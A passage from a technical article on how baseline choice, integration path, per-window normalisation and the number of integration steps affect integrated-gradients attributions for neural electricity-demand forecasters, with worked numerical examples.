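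"Absence of signal" is no easier to apply. For rainfall, zero means a dry hour. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) explains a classifier that reads pressure sensors on an aerofoil. One of its baselines is a pressure coefficient of zero, which corresponds to no aerodynamic load. Demand and temperature have no comparable value that represents an absence of signal. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, describes several ways to choose a baseline for image classifiers and the assumption each makes about what it means for a feature to be missing.

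### Candidates for a demand forecast

Suppose a linear forecaster multiplies the demand at 4:00 this morning, 6 gigawatts, by 0.5. The table gives the attribution to this reading under seven baselines, using invented but plausible values.

| Baseline | Value at 4:00 (GW) | Attribution (GW) | What the forecast is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in raw units | 0 | +3.00 | the forecast after a day without electricity |
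| Training mean | 7.0 | −0.50 | the forecast after 24 identical, average hours |
| Mean for the hour and season | 5.8 | +0.10 | the forecast after a typical day at this time of year |
| Last value repeated | 6.8 | −0.40 | the forecast after a day at the latest level |
| Same hour a week earlier | 6.2 | −0.10 | the forecast made from last week's window |
| Random noise | 8.3 | −1.15 | the forecast after a day without any pattern |
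| Inputs of the previous run | 6.1 | −0.05 | the forecast made before a meter reading was corrected |

All seven attributions are correct. They differ in how useful the comparison is and in what can go wrong with it.

Zero is the usual baseline for time series, according to *TIMING* (2025), a paper on explaining time-series classifiers. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) also calls zeros the default in most explanation frameworks, but warns that they are unrealistic and may lead to unreasonable explanations. For electricity demand in raw units, a series of zeros represents a blackout. A network that has never seen a blackout could forecast almost anything after one, so the difference being explained depends partly on how the network extrapolates. A baseline of raw zeros also tends to give large readings larger scores. According to *Local Additive Feature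 Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, these scores do not separate "important to the model" from "not equal to zero". For temperature, the zero point is also arbitrary, since 0 °C and 0 °F are different temperatures.

After standardisation, the same zeros represent the training mean, a common baseline for weather models. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) describes this baseline as a neutral atmospheric state. *Calibrating Attribution Proxies for Reward Allocation in Participatory Weather Sensing* (2026) uses the long-term mean of each weather variable, as does *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a graph-based model of the Earth system.

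Such a window may never occur, a drawback Higgs and colleagues also mention. For the grid operator, it is a day without a night or an evening peak. Every explanation then includes the ordinary daily cycle. Demand at 4:00, for example, is below the overall average almost every night, so it lowers the forecast almost every night. Where people heat in winter and cool in summer, the yearly mean temperature corresponds to a mild day with low demand, so both cold and heat raise the forecast, and the baseline forecast is below the average forecast. A flat window can also cause problems in networks that divide each window by its own standard deviation, which is then zero.

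Using the mean for each hour and season as the baseline removes the ordinary cycle, so the attributions show what was unusual about the last 24 hours. For weather, Higgs and colleagues list a mean that varies with the day of the year as a possible reference, along with a reference forecast and another member of an ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions). On an ordinary Tuesday, the attributions will all be close to zero even if the network depends heavily on the daily cycle, so this baseline is a poor choice for finding out which lags the network uses in general. A mean over all days of the week mixes five working days with two weekend days and describes neither. If demand has been growing, a ten-year mean is too low for the present, and the attributions for today's readings all include part of a decade of growth.

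Repeating the last value through the whole window separates the level of demand from its recent shape. It matches the simplest forecasting rule, which is to assume no change. However, lag 1 equals its own baseline value, so it always receives zero attribution, as in the row for (2, 2) above, even though it is often the most informative input. The aerofoil study uses a similar baseline that replaces each sensor's signal with its mean over the sample, and *GeoXplain* (2026) uses a smoothed copy of the input to explain forecasts from the weather model Aurora. A smoothed copy leaves only fine detail to explain, so a heatwave much broader than the smoothing would receive little attribution. Baselines of this kind also change with every window, so two days' attributions start from different baseline forecasts and are hard to compare.

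The window from a week earlier is real data, and operators already make this comparison when they ask why tomorrow's forecast is 300 megawatts higher than last Tuesday's. However, the attributions depend as much on last week as on this one. If last Tuesday was a public holiday, they will mostly reflect the holiday.

The baseline window also has to line up with the window being explained. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, explained a network that recognises physical activities from the heart's electrical signal. They rejected a baseline of zeros because no heart produces a signal like that, and used a recording of the same kind made at rest. A resting recording may begin at a different point in the heartbeat, which produces large differences unrelated to exercise. They therefore shift the resting signal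 by up to one heartbeat and keep the shift that gives the largest inner product with the signal being explained. Hourly demand is easier to align, because a shift of 168 hours matches both the hour and the weekday. For a comparison with last year, a shift of 364 days rather than 365 preserves the weekday. Clock changes and movable holidays such as Easter still need correcting by hand.

Random noise preserves the typical level and spread of a series but destroys its pattern, which makes it very unrealistic for demand. If each hour is drawn independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 gigawatts, the change from one hour to the next has a standard deviation of 2.1 gigawatts, far more than a real grid normally shows. The explanation from a single draw would also depend on the arbitrary choice of random seed.

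### Explaining a revised forecast

When someone asks why a forecast has changed, the obvious baseline is the previous run's inputs. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, by Xuan Mei and Junze Lin of JPMorgan Chase, uses this baseline for credit-loss forecasts. Bank analysts usually replace the old inputs with the new ones one at a time and record how much the forecast changes at each step. These changes add up to the whole revision, but the amount assigned to each input depends on the order of replacement. Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together, so analysts don't have to choose an order.

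Integrated gradients also takes little computation because it requires only one gradient for each integration step. With 20 inputs, exact Shapley values, which SHAP approximates, can require 2²⁰ − 2 (about a million) further runs of the forecasting system.

The main difficulty is that many changes between runs have no halfway point. The new loan file may contain different loans, and the bank may have replaced the model's code or made a management adjustment that either applies or doesn't. Mei and Lin recommend using a Shapley calculation for such changes, perhaps combined with gradients for the continuous inputs. Their paper is purely theoretical so far, and its results and discussion sections are still empty.

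If the window moves between runs, the grid operator can't use the old window as the baseline to explain a revised forecast. The forecast for 18:00 is 12 hours ahead at 6:00 but 11 hours ahead at 7:00, so the two runs take it from different outputs of the network, and lag 1 refers to a different hour of the day in each. Completeness applies to one output evaluated at two windows, and the 11-hour output for the old window is a forecast for 17:00. The old window can serve as the baseline when the start time stays fixed and only the data change, for example after a corrected meter reading or a new weather forecast.

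If someone has retrained the network between runs, the part of the revision due to retraining is the new network's forecast for the old inputs minus the old network's forecast for the same inputs. The operator can report that amount separately and attribute the rest to the change in inputs.

### Averaging over many baselines

If no single window is a fair reference, one can use many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed expected gradients, which averages the integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data:

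Eᵢⱼ = average of (xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ) × ∂F(X′ + α(X − X′))/∂xᵢⱼ over random X′ and α

Here X′ is a randomly chosen window from the data, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. Using many baselines was a response to a known fault of the black baseline for images, under which black pixels can never receive credit. With many baselines, an input automatically gets zero credit only if it matches all of them.

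Drawing both the baseline and the point on the path at random reduces computation. Full integrated gradients for 100 baselines with 50 integration steps each would take 5,000 gradients, whereas expected gradients takes one per draw and lets the user choose the number of draws. Erion and colleagues developed the method for use during training, where they add a penalty that encourages, for example, smoother attributions. One draw per training example was enough there because the errors average out over many examples. Explaining a single forecast takes many more draws because there are no other examples to average over. Mei and Lin advise reporting the standard error of the estimates and fixing the random seed so that others can reproduce them.

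Completeness now means that the attributions add up to the forecast minus the average of the baseline forecasts, although this holds only approximately with a finite number of draws. The average of the baseline forecasts generally differs from the forecast for the average baseline. In the two-lag example, suppose the data contain only the windows (0, 0) and (4, 4), in equal numbers.

| Reference for the window (2, 3) | Reference forecast | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Sum |
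|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over (0, 0) and (4, 4) | 22 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Their mean, (2, 2) | 18 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The forecast of 20 is below the average forecast but above the forecast for average inputs, so the attributions have a negative total relative to the first and a positive total relative to the second. These two reference forecasts differ by 4, the covariance of the two lags, because the model includes the product x₁x₂. Neighbouring lags of hourly demand are strongly correlated, so a nonlinear forecaster can easily produce such a gap. Before describing attributions from the training mean as contributions "relative to the average forecast", it helps to check that the two reference forecasts are close.

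Averaging can also hide disagreement between baselines. Lag 1 has an attribution of 7 with one baseline and −11 with the other, and the average of −2 matches neither. Reporting the spread across baselines would reveal the disagreement.

The user still has to choose which windows to draw from. Drawing from the whole training set compares the forecast with a typical forecast for any time of year, while drawing from January evenings compares it with a typical January evening. Each window really occurred, so it keeps its peaks, unlike the mean for the hour and season. Drawn windows are probably the best of the candidate baselines for explaining why today's forecast is high or low for the season. They are the wrong choice for explaining a revision because, as Mei and Lin note, the attributions then add up to the gap from an average reference forecast, not the change between two particular runs.

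Erion and colleagues tested expected gradients on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 scores of how well a method identifies the important ones. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of the scores, mostly by only 1 to 3%. They report a p-value of 0.00007, but they calculated it as if the scores were independent, and many are slight variations of one another.

### Comparisons of baselines in 2026

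Several papers from 2026 compare baselines by experiment, though on classifiers rather than forecasting models. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) explained how the image network ResNet18 classified 500 photographs. It scored each explanation by how strongly the classifier's output responded when the highest-ranked pixels were added or removed. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own method, which follows a different path, varied much less with the baseline, from 0.314 to 0.345.

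*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried twelve baselines with its own variant of the method, also on image classifiers, and found that none was consistently best. On one network, zeros, ones, random colours, the mean and the median all scored between 0.537 and 0.538 on a test that deletes pixels. Replacing zeros with the mean colour lowered a measure of the explanations' instability from 1.60 to 1.41 on one network but raised it from 1.07 to 2.74 on another.

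A test that scores explanations by deleting pixels has to replace those pixels with something, so it has a baseline too, and it may give better scores to explanations that use a similar one.

Šarčević and Frid (2026) compared two baselines on time series in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*. They trained a network to detect depression from two-second recordings of brain activity at 19 electrodes, using data from 70 patients and 70 healthy people. It classified 91% of the people correctly. They computed integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros and from Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data. When they ranked the electrodes by average absolute attribution, the rankings from the two baselines agreed well.

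This evidence is weaker than it seems because Šarčević and Frid had standardised the recordings, so zero was already the training mean and the noise was centred on it too. Averaging over 400 time steps and many people would also hide differences in timing, which matter most when asking which lags a forecaster uses. They also describe the second baseline as noise in their methods but call it "subject-specific local baselines" in their results, which leaves some doubt about what they compared.

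These papers generally treat sensitivity to the baseline as a defect. That makes sense for a classifier, where black, grey and blurred images are all meant to represent an image with no object in it. For a forecast, last week's window and the seasonal mean are meant to give different explanations. Explanations should be expected to agree only when their baselines represent the same comparison, such as seasonal means computed from three years of data and from five. If the ranking of the lags differs between those two, the operator should not rely on the ranking.

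## What happens on the path between the baseline and the input?

The user chooses the two ends of the path, but the attributions come from the gradients at the windows in between, which may be unlike any window in the training data. Suppose demand averaged 8 gigawatts over the last 24 hours, and no 24-hour window in the training data averages less than 5. With a baseline of zeros in raw units, average demand at the point α is 8α gigawatts, so every window with α below 0.625 is outside the range of the training data. These windows make up more than 60% of the path, and their gradients count as much as those near the actual window.

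Completeness does not stop attributions from depending on the network's slopes at unrealistic windows along the path. Training constrains the forecasts for realistic windows, but two networks that agree on all of those can have quite different slopes elsewhere. If they also agree at the baseline, their attributions for a realistic input have the same total, but they may divide it differently among the input values.

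If the baseline is all zeros in standardised units, demand stays near its usual level along the path, but the daily cycle is flatter at points closer to the baseline. A path from last week's window is usually more realistic, because a weighted average of two ordinary Tuesdays looks much like a Tuesday.

*TIMING* also objects that, with a baseline of zeros, every window on the path is a scaled-down copy of the input. If demand was 9 gigawatts at the evening peak and 6 at night, it is 4.5 and 3 halfway along the path, and the peak is still one and a half times the night-time level. The path never includes a day with normal night-time demand but no evening peak, so the attributions don't reflect how the network would respond to such a day.

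### Keeping parts of the window fixed

The TIMING method (short for Temporality-Aware Integrated Gradients) breaks up the pattern by leaving random parts of the window alone. Its creators designed it for classifiers with a baseline of zeros, and it works as follows:

1. Choose random segments of the window, each a run of consecutive time steps of one feature. These keep their actual values.
2. Scale all the other cells to a fraction α of their actual values, as ordinary integrated gradients would.
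3. Compute the gradient at this partly scaled window, and ignore it for the cells that kept their values.
4. Repeat for the other values of α, drawing new segments each time.
5. For each cell, average the gradients from the steps at which it was scaled, and multiply by the cell's actual value.

For hospital records with 48 hourly values of 32 measurements, the default is 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours. They may overlap, and they keep roughly 60% of the cells at their actual values. Computing a full path for every set of segments would be expensive. The paper shows that one can average over the segments at each point on the path instead, so the method needs only one gradient per step. (The printed algorithm counts a cell twice when two segments overlap. Anyone coding from it should count each cell at most once per step.)

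The resulting windows are closer to the actual one, but not necessarily more realistic. At α = 0.25, an afternoon hour scaled down from 8 gigawatts to 2 may be next to an evening hour that keeps its 9, a pattern no grid produces.

The method also does not satisfy completeness. *TIMING* states this as a proposition and explains it informally, but the earlier two-lag forecaster, f = 10 + 2x₁ + x₁x₂, is enough to prove it. The actual window is (2, 3), and each lag is equally likely to move or keep its value.

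| Lags that move | Forecast at the start of the path | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Lag 1 only | 10 | 10 | none | 10 |
| Lag 2 only | 14 | none | 6 | 6 |
| Average over the cases in which the lag moves | | 8.5 | 4.5 | 13 |

Each of the first three rows is complete for its own starting point. The last row averages lag 1 over one pair of cases and lag 2 over another, so its total of 13 is not the difference between any two forecasts. The forecast is only 10 above the forecast for a window of zeros.

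An operator explaining why a forecast is 600 megawatts above the reference therefore can't read these scores as shares of the 600. Rescaling them to sum to 600 would be arbitrary, and would fail whenever positive and negative scores nearly cancel. The gap between the scores' sum and the output difference also no longer measures numerical error, because a gap is expected even with exact integrals.

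One way to recover a meaningful total is to set a lag's attribution to zero whenever the lag keeps its value, and to average over all four cases, including the one in which neither lag changes. The attributions become 4.25 and 2.25. Their sum, 6.5, is the forecast of 20 minus 13.5, the average forecast at the four starting points. But that average is hard to interpret because it mixes an all-zero window with windows that contain real values. TIMING is more useful for ranking lags, which is how it was tested, than for dividing a forecast among them.

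### Bending or reweighting the path

Other methods keep the same baseline and input but change the path between them. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* measures the length of a path by the total rise and fall of the network's output along it, and looks for the shortest path. Such a path avoids steep regions where it can. For inputs with very few dimensions, the method samples a few thousand points, links neighbouring ones and finds the shortest route through them. For larger inputs, probably including a window of 48 numbers, it adjusts a curve by numerical optimisation.

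The paper's example is a small network that separates two crescent-shaped clouds of points. Its output is nearly flat away from the boundary between them. Ordinary integrated gradients still gave some points a large positive attribution for one coordinate and a large negative one for the other, because the straight paths to those points ran mostly through the steep region at the boundary. The bent paths gave similar attributions to points in the same cloud. They also did better than other methods on tests with photographs, but the paper doesn't test them on forecasting models.

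The attributions from the paper's shortest paths are complete, as they are for any path. The method is also meant to keep them from cancelling, so that their absolute values add up to the absolute difference in output. The paper claims to prove that its shortest paths always achieve this, which cannot be right. For f = x₁ − x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), every path gives attributions of 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, but the output changes by only 1.

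A forecaster would not want an explanation that rules out cancellation. If cold weather adds 0.6 gigawatts to the forecast and a public holiday removes 0.6, the forecast equals the reference, and such an explanation would have to give both inputs zero attribution.

A path that avoids steep regions may also pass through unrealistic windows. The same paper mentions another approach that uses diffusion models to keep the path near the training data. Where the output is flat, every path has zero length, so the shortest path isn't unique.

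A simpler change keeps the straight line but gives less weight to the windows near the baseline. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the attributions over many baselines placed along the original path. This is equivalent to weighting the gradients along that path, with weights that never decrease towards the input. If the baselines are spread evenly, the weight at each point is α. For the two-lag forecaster, the attributions then change from 7 and 3 to 4 and 2. The new attributions sum to 6, which is the forecast of 20 minus the average forecast along the path, 14. The least realistic windows get less weight, but the reference is now an average over the path, which includes them.

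### Networks that normalise each window

Many modern forecasters have nearly the opposite problem, because their networks receive the same input for every window on the path. These forecasters use reversible instance normalisation, which Kim, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*. It subtracts the window's mean from each value and divides by the window's standard deviation before the network runs, then undoes both operations on the forecast. *RevIN*, the code released with the paper, computes the mean and standard deviation separately for each feature.

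*NoRIN* (2026) calls instance normalisation "near-universal" in modern forecasting networks, and it often improves accuracy a great deal. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues tested it on PatchTST, a widely used network, in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (2026). On electricity data from customers and dates the network had not seen, the mean squared error of a 24-step forecast was 23.55 with ordinary standardisation and 0.93 with instance normalisation. On road traffic, though, the error rose from 6.51 to 7.30. Berthelier and colleagues point out that removing the window's level and scale can discard useful information.

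It also has a consequence for integrated gradients that follows from algebra alone. The derivation below assumes that the network normalises every feature over its window, that the small constant that prevents division by zero is negligible, and that the forecast is converted back using the target series. It also assumes that the gradient includes each input's effect on the mean and standard deviation.

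Let mⱼ and sⱼ be the mean and standard deviation of feature j over the window, and let feature 1 be demand, the series to forecast. The inner network g receives only the normalised values zᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − mⱼ)/sⱼ, so

F(X) = m₁ + s₁ × g(Z)

Now take a baseline that is constant over the lags, with the value cⱼ for feature j. At the point α on the path, each cell is αxᵢⱼ + (1 − α)cⱼ. The feature's mean is αmⱼ + (1 − α)cⱼ and its standard deviation is αsⱼ. Normalising the cell gives

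(αxᵢⱼ − αmⱼ)/(αsⱼ) = zᵢⱼ

Both α and the baseline have cancelled. The inner network receives exactly the same input everywhere on the path except at the baseline itself, where the standard deviation is zero. Converting its output back gives

F(αX + (1 − α)C) = αF(X) + (1 − α)c₁

where C is the baseline window. The forecast therefore moves in a straight line from c₁ to F(X). Because this equation holds for every window X, one can differentiate both sides with respect to xᵢⱼ. The left side becomes α times the slope at the path window, and the right side becomes α times the slope at the actual window, so the two slopes are equal. The average slope is just the slope at the actual window, and

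Aᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − cⱼ) × ∂F(X)/∂xᵢⱼ

This is Input×Gradient, measured from the baseline instead of from zero. One integration step gives the same result as a thousand, and the method is again subject to saturation, which integrated gradients was meant to solve.

The result for covariates (the features other than the target series) is stranger. Adding the same amount to every temperature in the window leaves the normalised temperatures unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by the same positive number. The first fact means that the temperature slopes sum to zero. The second means that the slopes multiplied by their temperatures also sum to zero. Together they imply that

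Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − cⱼ) × ∂F(X)/∂xᵢⱼ = 0

for every covariate j. However much the forecaster relies on temperature, its attributions over all lags sum to zero. The past values of demand receive the whole difference, F(X) − c₁.

### A small check, and what is already known

Suppose a forecasting model takes four lags of demand and temperature as input. Its forecast is the latest demand plus half a standard deviation of demand for each standard deviation that the latest temperature is below the window's average. The baseline is 7 gigawatts and 10 °C at every lag.

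| Lag | Demand (GW) | Slope | Attribution | Temperature (°C) | Slope | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.125 | 2.25 | 0 | −0.125 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 7 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | −1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | −0.125 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1 | 2.5 | | 0 | 0 |

Demand has a standard deviation of 1, and the latest temperature is one standard deviation below average, so the forecast is 9 + 0.5 = 9.5 gigawatts. The attributions sum to 2.5, the difference between the forecast and the baseline value of 7, as completeness requires. Temperature's total attribution is zero, even though the cold added 0.5 gigawatts to the forecast.

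Halfway along the path, demand is 8, 7, 8 and 7 and temperature is 5, 5, 7 and 7. The forecast is 8.25, halfway between 7 and 9.5, and the eight slopes at this point are the same as in the table.

The attributions to individual temperatures are no more reliable than their total. They double to 2.5 and −2.5 with a baseline of 20 °C, and all four are zero with a baseline of 0 °C. Yet the forecasts along the path are identical in all three cases, because this forecaster ignores the overall level of temperature.

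Saturation returns if the heating effect stops growing once the latest temperature is 0.8 standard deviations below average. The forecast is then 9.4, of which the cold accounts for 0.4. But all four temperature slopes are zero at the actual window, and therefore everywhere on the path, so temperature disappears from the explanation.

Published work on related networks supports the separate parts of this derivation. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved that integrated gradients from a zero baseline equal Input×Gradient in homogeneous networks, whose output doubles when all the inputs double. Removing the bias, a constant, from each layer makes many image classifiers homogeneous. In three such classifiers, the two methods differed by at most 1.2% on average, compared with 79 to 98% in the ordinary versions. Hesse and colleagues present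 this equality as an advantage because a single gradient replaces an integral that takes much more computation. A forecaster with instance normalisation gets the same saving without any change to its layers, but an exact integral is of little help when the inner network's input never changes along the path.

Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, derived the two sums for the target series. If shifting and rescaling the input shifts and rescales the output in the same way, the slopes sum to 1, and the inputs, each multiplied by its slope, sum to the output. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, showed that a linear forecaster with instance normalisation outputs a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that sum to 1, plus a constant times the window's standard deviation.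 With the temperatures held fixed, the example has this form, since its forecast is the latest demand plus 0.5 times the standard deviation. The standard deviation term makes even a "linear" forecaster slightly nonlinear and is the reason lags 2 to 4 have nonzero slopes.

The closest parallel to the vanishing covariates comes from Transformers, the networks behind most language models. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) exam ​ines the layers that normalise activations inside these networks. The Input×Gradient scores at the input of such a layer sum to only ε/(ε + variance) of those at its output, where ε is a small stabilising constant. With ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, about a hundred-thousandth of the total remains. A covariate also passes through a layer of this kind, and the last step restores level and scale only for the target series.

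Two large pretrained forecasters appear to meet the main condition, at least for single series. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested whether shifting and rescaling a window shifts and rescales the forecast in the same way. Doubling a real window exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecast. Adding 1,000 to the window changed the average error by 0.78%, which they blame on low-precision arithmetic. TimesFM 2.5 deviated by less than one part in a million. They did not compute attributions, so for these models too, the consequence for integrated gradients is still derived rather than measured.

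### When the code breaks the assumptions

The stabilising constant matters when a feature barely varies, such as rainfall in a dry week. If the software adds 0.00001 to a variance of zero, it divides by the square root, about 0.003, which multiplies the slopes by roughly 300. With a baseline of average rainfall, single dry hours can then receive very large attributions that cancel in the total. A baseline of zero rainfall avoids this because every dry hour equals its baseline value.

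Completeness also depends on how the code computes gradients. In Unit8's *layer norm variants*, part of the Darts forecasting library, the mean and standard deviation are detached, meaning that automatic differentiation treats them as constants. The resulting gradients are not the true gradients of the forecast, so completeness fails. The layer normalises only the series to be forecast, so covariates keep their level and their attributions need not sum to zero. If code like this normalised both features in the example, demand would get 2 gigawatts and temperature 2.5, a total of 4.5 for a forecast difference of 2.5.

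Ali and colleagues deliberately detach only the standard deviation. In the example, this attributes 2 gigawatts to demand and 0.5 to temperature, as one would hope. The attributions sum to the correct total here because the inner network is linear and has no constant term. With a nonlinear network, they generally would not.

### Baselines that escape

The baseline needs a pattern across the lags that differs from the pattern in the actual window. The mean for each hour and season, last week's window and windows drawn from the data usually meet this requirement. Random noise does too, though it is unrealistic. A window with the same shape at a different level does not, because normalisation removes the difference. No constant baseline helps, whether it consists of zeros, training means or the last value repeated, and neither does averaging over several constant baselines.

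The baseline needs a separate pattern for each covariate. If it has a realistic daily cycle for demand but a constant temperature, the temperature attributions still sum to zero, because the normalised temperatures never change along the path.

Suppose the baseline in the example is a typical day with demand of 8, 6, 8 and 6 gigawatts and temperatures of 6, 9, 6 and 3 °C. The latest temperature equals that day's average, so the baseline forecast is 8. Demand now accounts for 1 of the 1.5 gigawatts to explain, and temperature accounts for 0.5.

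Changing the route or the weights is less useful here. From a constant baseline, the forecast moves steadily in one direction along the straight line, so no other path has a smaller total rise and fall, and the path of least resistance can stay straight. Spreading baselines evenly along the line halves every attribution, so their ranking stays the same. TIMING does change the pattern, because it keeps the values of some segments while shrinking the rest, but it loses completeness.

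If no patterned baseline suits the question, the path can start after the normalisation step, with the normalised values moving from zero to their actual values while the window's mean and standard deviation stay fixed. In the example, the baseline forecast is then 8 gigawatts, the window's average demand, and demand gets 1 gigawatt of credit and temperature 0.5. With the capped heating effect, temperature gets its full 0.4, because the path now passes through the range where temperature still affects the forecast. These attributions explain only how the forecast differs from the recent average, so "temperature at lag 1" now gets credit for that hour being colder than the rest of the window.

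## How many integration steps are enough?

A computer cannot evaluate the gradient at every window on the path. Software instead evaluates it at m points, the integration steps, and replaces the integral with a weighted sum:

Aᵢⱼ ≈ (xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ) × Σₖ wₖ × ∂F(X′ + αₖ(X − X′))/∂xᵢⱼ

Here αₖ is the position of point k on the path and wₖ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. A single point is enough for linear forecasters, and for networks with instance normalisation when the baseline is constant, because their slopes do not change along the path. For other forecasters, the number of points and their placement affect the attributions.

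Captum offers five rules for placing the points:

| Rule | Points | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand | 1/m, 2/m, …, 1 | 1/m each |
| Left-hand | 0, 1/m, …, (m − 1)/m | 1/m each |
| Midpoint | the middle of each of m equal intervals | 1/m each |
| Trapezoid | 0, 1/m, …, 1 | 1/m, but half that at the two ends |
| Gauss–Legendre | m uneven points, denser near the ends | unequal, smaller near the ends |

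The trapezoid rule averages the right-hand and left-hand rules. It needs m + 1 gradients because it includes both ends of the path. The Gauss–Legendre rule chooses the positions and weights together so that m points integrate every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly (Liu, 2025, *Asymptotic Error Analysis of Gauss Quadrature for Nonsmooth Functions*). With one point, it is the midpoint rule. With two, it uses α = 0.211 and α = 0.789, weighted equally, and is exact even for a slope that grows with the cube of α.

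Published descriptions of the summation rule are careless. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) printed a right-hand sum, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) describes it as a left-hand one. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (Bhat and Raychowdhury, 2023) prints a sum over m + 1 points and divides it by m. Taken literally, that formula makes every attribution of a linear forecaster 10% too large at 10 steps.

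### The error of the right-hand rule

Let g(α) again be the forecast at point α on the path, so that g′(α) is its rate of change. The right-hand rule divides the path into m intervals of width 1/m and applies the rate at the end of each interval to the whole interval. If the rate rises steadily by an amount d within an interval, the excess is a triangle with base 1/m and height d, which has an area of d/2m. Over the whole path, the rises add up to g′(1) − g′(0). The sum of the attributions is therefore too large by about

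(g′(1) − g′(0)) / 2m

In the two-lag example, f = 10 + 2x₁ + x₁x₂ with window (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), the forecast along the path is 10 + 4α + 6α². Its rate of change is 4 + 12α, which rises from 4 to 16. With m steps, the error is 12/(2m) = 6/m, so the attributions sum to 10 + 6/m instead of 10.

| Steps | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 7.15 | 3.15 | 10.3 |
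| 50 | 7.06 | 3.06 | 10.12 |
| Exact | 7 | 3 | 10 |

With one step, the right-hand rule uses only the gradient at the actual window, so the first row is the same as Input×Gradient. Doubling the number of steps halves the error.

By the same reasoning, each cell's error is the change in its slope from the baseline to the actual window, times the change in its value, divided by 2m. Both lags have an error of 3/m here, but lag 2 has the smaller attribution, so at 10 steps its attribution is 10% too high, while lag 1's is 4% too high.

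The formula uses gradients only at the two ends, so an operator can estimate the number of steps in advance. In this example, keeping the error in the sum to at most 5% takes 12 steps, and keeping it to at most 1% takes 60.

The left-hand rule has the same error with the opposite sign, so the two errors cancel in the trapezoid rule. In the two-lag example, the trapezoid and midpoint rules are exact for any number of steps because the slopes rise linearly. Computing one more gradient, at the baseline, is enough to turn a right-hand sum into a trapezoid sum.

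### Networks with smooth slopes

The choice of rule matters most when the slopes change smoothly. Many recurrent forecasters are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), whose units use two smooth S-shaped functions, tanh and the sigmoid. Suppose a forecast follows tanh(3α) along the path, rising quickly and then levelling off at 0.9951.

| Rule | Gradients | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand | 10 | 0.8464 | −0.1487 |
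| Left-hand | 10 | 1.1434 | +0.1484 |
| Midpoint | 10 | 0.9951 | +0.00007 |
| Trapezoid | 11 | 0.9949 | −0.00015 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 5 | 0.9951 | +0.00005 |

The right-hand rule would need about 10,000 steps to match the accuracy of the trapezoid rule with 10. Doubling the number of steps cuts the error of the midpoint and trapezoid rules to about a quarter, and that of the right-hand rule to about half. The error of the Gauss–Legendre rule falls exponentially as points are added if the slope is analytic, which roughly means smooth enough to equal its own Taylor series. Using 10 points instead of 5 would reduce the error here to less than one ten-millionth.

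These rates apply only when the steps are much shorter than the distance over which the slope changes. If a unit switches from off to on within 2% of the path, 10 evenly spaced points can miss the switch.

Two studies of LSTMs used the right-hand rule. *NeuralHydrology* (2019) explains a hydrological network that takes 365 days of 5 weather variables as input, using 1,000 steps and a baseline of zeros. *HMM-LSTM Fusion Model for Economic Forecasting* (2025) explains a forecaster of US inflation that takes 24 monthly lags as input, and uses only 50 steps to limit computation. It describes the resulting values as "just an approximation" but does not estimate the error. The midpoint rule would probably have been more accurate in both cases for the same number of gradients.

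### Networks with kinks

In a ReLU network, the slope jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. For example, if f = ReLU(x − 0.33) and x goes from 0 to 1, the slope is 0 up to 0.33 and 1 after that, so the exact attribution is 0.67. With 10 steps of the right-hand rule, the slope is 1 at seven points, from 0.4 to 1, which gives 0.70. With 20 steps, the slope is 1 at 14 points, which gives 0.70 again.

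| Steps | Right-hand | Trapezoid | Gauss–Legendre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.648 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.651 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.682 |

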